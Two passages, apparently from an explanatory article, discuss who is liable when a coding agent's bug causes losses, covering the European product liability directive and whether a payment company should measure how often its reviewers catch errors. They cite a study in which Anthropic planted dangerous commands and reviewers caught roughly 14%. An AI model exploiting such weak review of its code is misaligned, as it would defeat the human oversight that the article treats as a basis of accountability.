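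The new European directive wouldn't help the shop, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover lost sales. If the same bug had destroyed a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the company that supplied the software. A claim against the coding agent's maker is less clear. The directive covers manufacturers of defective components, but courts have yet to decide whether the maker of a coding agent is the manufacturer of the code the agent writes for customers.

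Lawyers might advise the payment company not to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A catch rate of 14%, roughly what Anthropic found when it planted dangerous commands, would be as awkward in court as McGee's 23 strikeouts. But not measuring is also risky, because courts can ask what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Now that Anthropic has published its result, a company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected engineers to approve code without reading it.
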